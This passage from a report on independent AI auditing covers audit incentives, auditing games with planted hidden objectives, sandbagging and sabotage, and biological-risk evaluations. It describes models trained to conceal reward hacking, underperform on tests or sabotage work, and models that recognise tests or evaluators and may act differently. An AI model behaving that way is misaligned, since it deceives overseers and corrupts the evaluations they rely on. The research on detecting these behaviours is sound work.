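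In a second paper on Gujarat, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo and colleagues compared 17 audit firms working under the old system. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, and for seven the gap was statistically significant. But a few firms were accurate, and they had survived even though most customers wanted a favourable report. Firms at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged 12% more than those at the 25th, although with so few firms this difference could be chance. The more accurate firms' clients also received 22% fewer costly penalties.

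The most likely explanation is that cleaner plants paid for an accurate auditor to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide. The regulator's head said his staff could tell good auditors from bad ones. An auditor's reputation for accuracy was therefore useful to plants that wanted the regulator to believe them, while the other plants hired lenient auditors.

AI companies may divide in the same way. A developer trying to convince a sceptical government has a reason to hire a demanding evaluator, and one that only needs a certificate to close a sale has a reason to avoid them. Compulsory audits, like those due in Illinois from 2028, will bring in companies that would never have chosen an audit, and a good reputation will matter less to the auditors who serve them.

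### What could replace the client's cheque

Each of the usual remedies changes a different part of the auditor's calculation.

Random assignment, or assignment by a regulator, stops the client from choosing a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one. It requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had several dozen firms for one fairly standard task, but frontier AI has far fewer, and some would be ineligible to audit a particular developer because they share an investor with it. Assignments would also have to last several years, because auditors need time to learn a developer's systems. Some evidence suggests that assignment alone doesn't achieve much. South Korean regulators have sometimes chosen auditors for particular companies, and the usual indicators of audit quality were no higher at those companies. However, the regulators also selected the companies, so this comparison is weaker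 evidence than Gujarat's random assignment.

Under pooled or public funding, no client pays its own auditor directly, though the industry can still bear the cost through a levy. The AI Safety Fund, which developers helped pay for, is already a small pool of this kind, although without compulsory audits. An auditor paid from a pool has to please whoever runs it, which is an improvement only if they want accurate results. The researchers in Gujarat, who raised the money and ran the scheme themselves, had every reason to want accuracy, but a government that has promised voters a thriving AI industry might not. A flat fee also gives the auditor a reason to do as little as possible unless someone checks the work.

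Rotation limits how much future business one client can offer an auditor. It may also bring in people who catch what their predecessors had stopped noticing, which would fit the finding that repeat visits to factories turn up fewer violations. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and its audits were still largely false, because an auditor known to be lenient could always find another plant to audit. Each change of auditor also loses knowledge of the client. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of compulsory rotation before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, but Congress left it out.

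Banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit matters when the client spends more on consulting than on the audit. In the first example, the auditor with a 10% chance of exposure did better by being honest. If the same client also buys $1 million of consulting, an honest auditor risks $1.5 million and loses $750,000 on average. That is more than the $500,000 expected penalty for a false pass, so the auditor now gains by being lenient. Many Gujarat auditors also worked as consultants, and plants that hired a consultant paid more on average for consulting than for their audits. The drawback of a ban in AI is that some firms with the right skills might give up auditing rather than stop selling protective software.

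Liability raises the penalty for a dishonest report. At a 2% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $12.5 million to outweigh the $250,000 that an honest report costs the evaluator. A small evaluator couldn't pay that, so the threat would mean little unless the evaluator carried insurance, and an insurer might refuse to cover work with no agreed standards. Courts would also have to distinguish a dishonest report from one that missed a problem by mistake.

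In this example, back-checks that raise the chance of exposure from 2% to 10% make honesty the better choice without changing the penalty, and they do so more cheaply than any plausible fine could. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of being back-checked, an auditor who fakes ten visits has about an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that their whole package costs about $1,300 per plant and brings about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

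If a regulator could adopt only two of these measures, random assignment and back-checks would be a sensible choice. Together they remove the auditor's reward for leniency and make leniency risky, and they can work even if the auditee still pays the auditor, at a fixed price. This judgement is based on the incentives, since no experiment has tested the pair on its own.

### When there is no smoke to measure

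A back-check needs something definite to check. The engineers in Gujarat could sample the same chimney with the same kind of equipment, typically ten days after the auditor, and calculate the auditor's error. AI evaluations often leave much more room for judgement. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how the model's cheating was scored, so two honest evaluators could have published very different figures from the same test runs.

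This gives a lenient auditor a safer option than lying. It can pick whichever defensible method makes the client look best and describe that method openly in the report. Since the report then contains nothing false, the chance of exposure is close to zero, and even a very large penalty won't deter the auditor. An accuracy bonus wouldn't help much either, because it would reward the auditor for agreeing with the second evaluator, who might have used the same flawed test. One partial solution is to set the method and the scoring rules before anyone sees the results.

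For reputation to deter false audits, the truth must also come out eventually. In the model of credit ratings, investors discover a false rating when the bond defaults. But an auditor that wrongly passes an AI system as safe from misuse can keep its good name, because the system may never cause a disaster, or may contribute to one without anyone tracing it back to the audit.

Some questions in AI and biotechnology audits can be answered nearly as definitely as how much smoke a factory emits. A second examiner can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised before release, whether a DNA manufacturer shipped a particular order, or whether vials from a given batch are sterile. Regulators could apply the Gujarat package to such questions with few changes, although an AI developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the model for the second examiner.

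Better incentives also can't supply a skill auditors lack. The Gujarat auditors knew how to measure smoke, so once they had a reason to be honest, they could report accurately. If an AI auditor and the second examiner both miss a hidden behaviour in a model, the back-check will confirm a false pass. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the overseer secretly changes the thing under inspection and sees whether the auditor reports the change. To do this with an AI model, the overseer would plant a fault in it.

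## Experiments in which auditors look for planted flaws

Researchers have tested AI auditors by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether the auditor finds it, much as proficiency tests check laboratories. In these exercises, called auditing games, one group prepares the models and another investigates them without knowing what the first group did. Repeating the exercise over many models gives the auditor's miss rate, and including some models without a flaw gives the false alarm rate.

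### A hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks high scores in training instead of the behaviour the scores are meant to reward. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it.

Three successes in four attempts show that skilled people can find a concealed objective in at least one model. Their success rate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%. The game also didn't include a model without a concealed objective, so it couldn't measure false alarms. But teams had to name the objective, so they couldn't win just by saying that the model had one.

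### AI agents as auditors

The four teams couldn't repeat the audit once they knew what the planted flaw was. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* says it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics. Researchers can run an AI agent as many times as they like, because it starts each run without knowing the flaw.

In July 2025 Anthropic gave its agent the same model to investigate, with tools for searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early theories. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The data search and internal tools were key to success, and a tester with only black-box access would have neither. Anthropic had also used this test to develop the agent, so these rates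 may overstate its ability.

A second Anthropic agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. A third agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the method to 56 models in AuditBench. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if at least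 one guess was right. This rule is generous, because a client given ten suspected flaws would still have to work out which one was real.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model continues pieces of raw text, which a helper AI writes in bulk | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, in settings from a helper AI | 53.2% |
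| The model continues answers that a helper AI has begun | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper AI mattered because the agent made poor use of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it had to write its own pieces of text, it never tried the technique. Some tools also distracted it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test theories taken from the summaries. One model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, and although Petri's summaries described this directly, agents still mistook it for sycophancy.

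A stronger agent would probably do better. Liu and Yang used the much newer GPT-6 Astra as their auditor, and it nearly always found the fault, though the statistical models it examined were far simpler than a chatbot.

### Which flaws the agents found

Just by chatting, the AuditBench agent reliably found flaws that show up in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. It found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. With Petri's summaries, the second figure rose to 41, but the figure for animal welfare fell to 37. An auditor would do best to use both methods separately and combine the results.

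Flaws that appear only in particular circumstances were harder to find. Some models had a bias against AI regulation that emerged when a user discussed specific legislation. In one group of these models, the agent found the bias in one run of 16 with chat alone and in 14 or 15 with the best tools. Other models gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this until it had a tool that made the model write users' messages. The model then invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how it treated them. The agent succeeded with this tool in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

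The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like future frontier models. A single detection rate for AI auditors would therefore be misleading.

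Researchers can also fail to plant a flaw properly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) rechecked 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. If an auditor missed the flaw in one of the other six, the flaw may have been weak or absent. The percentages above come from a larger set of models. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' own measurements, all of those models showed their planted behaviour more than the original model did.

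An error in the training data initially made some models in that larger set invent the user's next message and carry on the conversation alone. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts the researchers sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

### Games with clean models

Two later games mixed flawed models with clean ones, and the results were very different.

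Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could spot sandbagging, which is when a model hides how capable it is. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A team of three or four auditors received five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three clean models.

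The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance. Retraining was still the most useful method. Training on a single worked example from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. Retraining sometimes improved the clean models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers retrain models this way before measuring their capabilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

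*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two clean models. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results.

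Bowman correctly identified which three of the five models were saboteurs. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model. The agent's own report exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost these warnings when it averaged and summarised thousands of notes. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

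The saboteurs were "overt", to use the title's word, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. They also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Bowman more chances to catch them. But the clean models behaved worse than the models Anthropic sells, so the saboteurs stood out less.

Five right answers are also a small sample. By the formula for clean runs of tests, auditors who catch all three saboteurs could still have a miss rate of up to 63%, and auditors who clear both clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one team of auditors can't support any statistical guarantee.

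### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

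Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The bound assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

Other researchers have looked for signs that models recognise tests even when nobody asks whether they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an analysis that found internal activity consistent with recognising a test in about 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

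Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in hazardous situations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The two sets of episodes may have differed in other ways, though, and one model noted that its surroundings were simulated and acted unsafely anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. One experiment on openly available reasoning models found that stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour, while another found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

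The mere possibility that a model behaves differently when it suspects a test can ruin an audit. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model often said it suspected it was being tested. Apollo therefore judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator, apparently Apollo, that declined to issue an assessment for this reason. Declining was the honest choice, and it would have been harder for an auditor whose fee depended on delivering a verdict.

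Hua and colleagues planted a flaw by training a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Auditors might use the same method to counter test recognition, but they would need access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues suggest an easier step, publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is.

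### Models that recognise the auditor

A model may also have information about who is testing it. Coding assistants such as Claude Code include the user's email address in the model's input, and models have learned a good deal about well-known people. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, Transluce, August 2026) examined what happens when the user's name changes and the task stays the same. The study used 280 identities in four equal groups: famous people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

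Claude models did four tasks for each of them, with about 100 questions per task. They predicted what they would do in an ethical dilemma, estimated their chance of solving a hard problem, graded another answer, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful. Compared with ordinary users, famous AI people got the following:

- Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said.
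- It was 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the hard problems.
- Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.
- It reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points in the dilemmas and 10 in the borderline requests.

Outright refusals were about as common as for everyone else. The average shifts were small, but those for a few people were much larger. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points. The researchers stress that these shifts imply nothing about the people named.

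They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The user's identity or a possible test came up in under 3% of the reasoning from the newest GPT and Claude models, so an auditor reading it would rarely notice the effect.

Zhong and colleagues point out that they mostly measured answers to fixed questions, not performance in critical work. They also ran the full study only on tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Several tasks with more objective answers showed no effect, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts contained reward hacking. The effect is therefore real for some kinds of question, but its average across everything an auditor might ask is probably smaller than the figures above. Which people matter most also varies between models. On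 GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Askell ranked only 45th and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, came first.

An evaluator who logs in with a METR or Apollo address may thus be testing a slightly different model from the one a customer gets. Invented employees of AI organisations also produced shifts in the same direction, though smaller ones, so using an unknown evaluator gives only partial protection. Evaluators who work inside a developer under company accounts would be more exposed than most. As a precaution, auditors could repeat part of the audit under ordinary names and report any difference. Conversely, many tests use made-up people and companies, so they can't show how a model treats real, powerful ones.

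Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found experts divided over what else to do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when the model has no cue that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that a random sample of real conversations won't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right. Real conversations are a good check on whether test results were accurate, but most arrive after the release that the audit was supposed to inform.

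### From planted flaws to natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity in ways that researchers can read. A natural flaw may be more diffuse. The auditors also know that the organisers have probably planted something, so they keep looking when an ordinary auditor might stop. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, three of the five models had planted flaws, presumably a far higher share than in real audits. If fewer models were flawed, a larger share of an auditor's accusations would be false.

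Planted flaws can also be harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues' auditors faced opponents who had designed the models to mislead them, as a malicious developer might. No one has deliberately hidden an accidental flaw, and the model's reasoning may reveal it.

The human auditors in these games were researchers, and none of them stood to lose a client by reporting a flaw. The games therefore measure auditors' skill but not the effect of the incentives that badly distorted audits in Gujarat. They also test only the search for bad behaviour in a model, not whether a compliance auditor would notice a false record planted in a developer's files.

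Evidence about natural flaws is scarcer, because usually nobody knows how many there are. For example, when METR wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it knew of some minor misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that similar behaviour remained undiscovered. It also thought that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the assessment. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

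## Outside tests of biological risk from AI models

The only complete test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would be to let them try. Nobody can therefore check an auditor's findings against a known answer, as an overseer can after planting a fault in a model. Developers instead rely on partial tests that aim to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. Only trials with a comparison group measure uplift directly.

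| Kind of test | Who supplies it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | SecureBio, Center for AI Safety | What the model knows when an expert asks |
| Red-teaming by biologists | Frontier Design Group, panels of hired experts | How useful specialists think the model's help is |
| Trials with and without the model | Active Site | How much more people achieve when they have the model |

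### Questions written by virologists

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, made with the Center for AI Safety. Jasper Götting and colleagues published it in April 2025. Its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the test therefore measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

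Virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. In its 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 58%. Anthropic regards any score at or above the experts' average as notable, but its recent models score so far above it that the test hardly separates them. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order even though the models themselves had not changed.

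Scores from different developers may not be comparable either. Beam's developers used only the 107 questions that don't need images and warned readers not to treat the result as a score on the full test. They also used a newer set, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because they could be used as weapons.

Question sets remain popular because they are easy to repeat and compare. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that they made up about 40% of the biological tests in Anthropic's system cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's.

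Other automated tests give the model longer tasks, including two in virology that SecureBio developed with the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic plans to drop another SecureBio test, which measures whether a model can get around the checks on DNA orders, because the automatic grading may reject workable answers and accept useless ones. That is a good reason to drop the test, but it also means that Anthropic is deciding which outside tests its own model takes.

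### Biologists hired to probe the model

Anthropic described an early project of this kind in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, soon after AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 to have their systems tested internally and externally. Anthropic noted that the work took a lot of time and specialist knowledge.

Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means no help beyond textbooks and simple web searches, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means rare insights of the kind only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0.

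*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, estimates that these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts. With so few people, the result depends heavily on whom the company hires.

The red-teamers generally tested an earlier version of the model with its safeguards against harmful requests removed, because refusals would have hidden what it could do. That version still occasionally refused requests.

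As a harmless substitute for a weapons exercise, Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with AI specialists and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the AI model. But no team worked without it, so the exercise can't show how much of the success was due to the model.

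### A randomised trial at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who did not. Active Site, the researchers' organisation, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked.

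For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the researchers kept them unconnected for safety. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

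The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous conversations. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three, compared with five in the internet group.

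| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Prediction by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI access greatly lowering the success rate, raising it to more than two and a half times the other group's, or anything in between. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It rules out the very large effect that some people feared, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

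The secondary results lean towards some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the test looked only for improvement, which makes it easier to pass than a test for a difference in either direction. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the corresponding rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, so their statement that AI "did improve" cell culture is slightly too strong.

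The AI group succeeded with the cells about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance of some benefit is about 86%.

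The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded the work with grants. The Forum represents AI developers, who have an interest in a reassuring result. The funders had no authority over the design, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, so a funder would have struggled to influence the numbers. But the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

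### High scores and small effects

By mid-2025 leading models, including some that were available in the trial, were already outscoring experts on biology question sets. Their effect in the trial was modest partly because a virologist writes the questions in such a set, using the right terms and including the details that matter, while a novice with a dish of dying cells may not know which details matter.

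Novices also can't tell when the model is wrong. Mythos 5.1 beat the experts' average on the VCT but still got 42% of the questions wrong. Anthropic's red-teamers observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. In the trial, models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for the DNA task. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

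Some of the work depends on manual skill and visual judgment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show what sterile technique and healthy cells look like.

Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. More skilled users might have gained more. But the heaviest users did no better than others at growing cells, which suggests that more time with the model was not enough by itself.

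### What a later trial might find

Because the trial assigned participants at random, it is the strongest evidence here about cause and effect, but it estimates only an average effect for these novices, these tasks and models from mid-2025. A few unusually able people could gain a lot without changing the average much, and they might be the ones to worry about. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more, which they could do only for cell culture, and found none.

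The trial included no experts, who are better able to use a model's advice and reject its mistakes. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Even without new models, some participants who had reached the later steps might have finished if they had been given more than eight weeks.

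Repeating the trial with current models would help, but the results would come too late to inform a release. The last session took place in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within seven weeks of each other, which is less time than the participants spent in the laboratory. Researchers can use trials to measure how well quicker tests predict what people achieve, and developers can then run those tests before each release.

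### From results to a threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

The question sets and longer virology tasks mainly inform the CB-1 decision. Anthropic says it is hard to be certain whether Mythos 5.1 meets that threshold, so it treats the model as if it does. It uses filters to block dangerous conversations, limits who can be exempted from the filters, and secures the model's weights against theft. This is a sensible response to weak evidence because the safeguards don't depend on anyone first proving the danger.

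CB-2 depends much more on the opinions of red-teamers. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short because it had few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor calibration, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reached the same decision, mainly because the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the same weaknesses. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

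OpenAI uses a similar scale. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a model specialised in biology that reached the "High" threshold but not "Critical".

In each case, outsiders supply some of the measurements and the developer draws the overall conclusion. The developer can also change the threshold, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its recent policy changes. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the biological evidence, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to examine for other risks. SecureBio has reviewed one of Anthropic's broader risk reports. The Mythos reviewers want such a review for every major model, by an assessor who can see the unpublished data and state a conclusion publicly.

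Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes parts of the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). None of the reports the test teams wrote with the model scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours without the model.

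Participants' opinions about whether AI helps them deserve little weight. Over the weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

### Would the tests catch a sudden change?

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have reversed it. He also expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and doubts that Anthropic's method will reveal this in advance.

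His worry is reasonable, because small improvements can compound into a large one when every step of a project has to work. If a project has five independent steps and a better model raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 80%, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to 33%. Anthropic's case against CB-2 also consists mostly of a short list of the model's weaknesses. A new model, or a new way of using an old one, could remove several of them while its scores on virology questions barely changed.

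The tests could also underestimate a model that is already capable enough. One test is an RNA design task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which has tested 57 people on it. The outside reviewers compared wages with the price of running Mythos 5.1 and calculated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They recommend showing how the model's score changes with a bigger budget, which had a large effect in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

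Anthropic's safeguards partly answer Mowshowitz. The company applied the same expanded biological protections to Mythos 5.1 as to Mythos 5, although it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. If the tests had missed a change, most attackers would still have faced those protections. This works less well for approved organisations because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they can apply to use Mythos, the version of the model that does not have all the safeguards of the public version, Fable.

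Testers might get earlier warning by scoring each step of a task, as Hong and colleagues did. If more novices reach the later steps with each generation of models, testers should be able to see that trend before many novices complete the whole task.

### A standard for describing the tests

Outsiders can't judge a developer's biological risk tests if the system card doesn't explain how they were run. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that many system cards omit basic details. For its o3 model, for example, OpenAI changed a published multiple-choice test to require open-ended answers. That made the test harder and more realistic, but readers couldn't compare the score with earlier ones without knowing exactly what had changed. Some reports gave results only for models with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be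 if someone bypassed the safeguards.

STREAM is a checklist of 28 items in six groups: the threat a test addresses, how the test works and who grades it, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with humans, and the conclusions drawn. One item covers which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which Mowshowitz found missing for Mythos 5.2. Others cover how long the developer had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone notably disagreed.

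Publishing some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the checklist, all of which predate it.

The checklist grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a poor test could still get a high grade. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, some from frontier AI companies, and two of the paper's authors work at SecureBio, which supplies several of the tests. The first version applies only to question sets and other automated benchmarks, though it gives preliminary guidance on trials. It doesn't yet cover expert red-teaming, on which Anthropic's CB-2 decisions mostly depend.

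## Undercover tests and surprise inspections in biotechnology

In most of the tests described so far, the organisation knew it was being tested and could take extra care, so the results tend to show it at its best. In a covert test, the examiner poses as an ordinary customer and the staff handle the request as they would any other, so the result is evidence of their ordinary conduct.

An unannounced inspection is less of a surprise than an undercover test because staff know about it once the inspectors arrive, but they haven't had weeks to tidy up the records. Inspectors can also open filing cabinets, while a covert examiner sees only what a customer sees.

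### Three review boards and an invented device

In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, began an undercover test of the boards that approve clinical trials. Kutz (2009) reported the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. Investigators invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. They forged the researcher's medical licence and gave the device features that matched several of the government's examples of "significant risk" devices. They then sent three commercial boards a plan to test the device on people, communicating with them only by email and fax.

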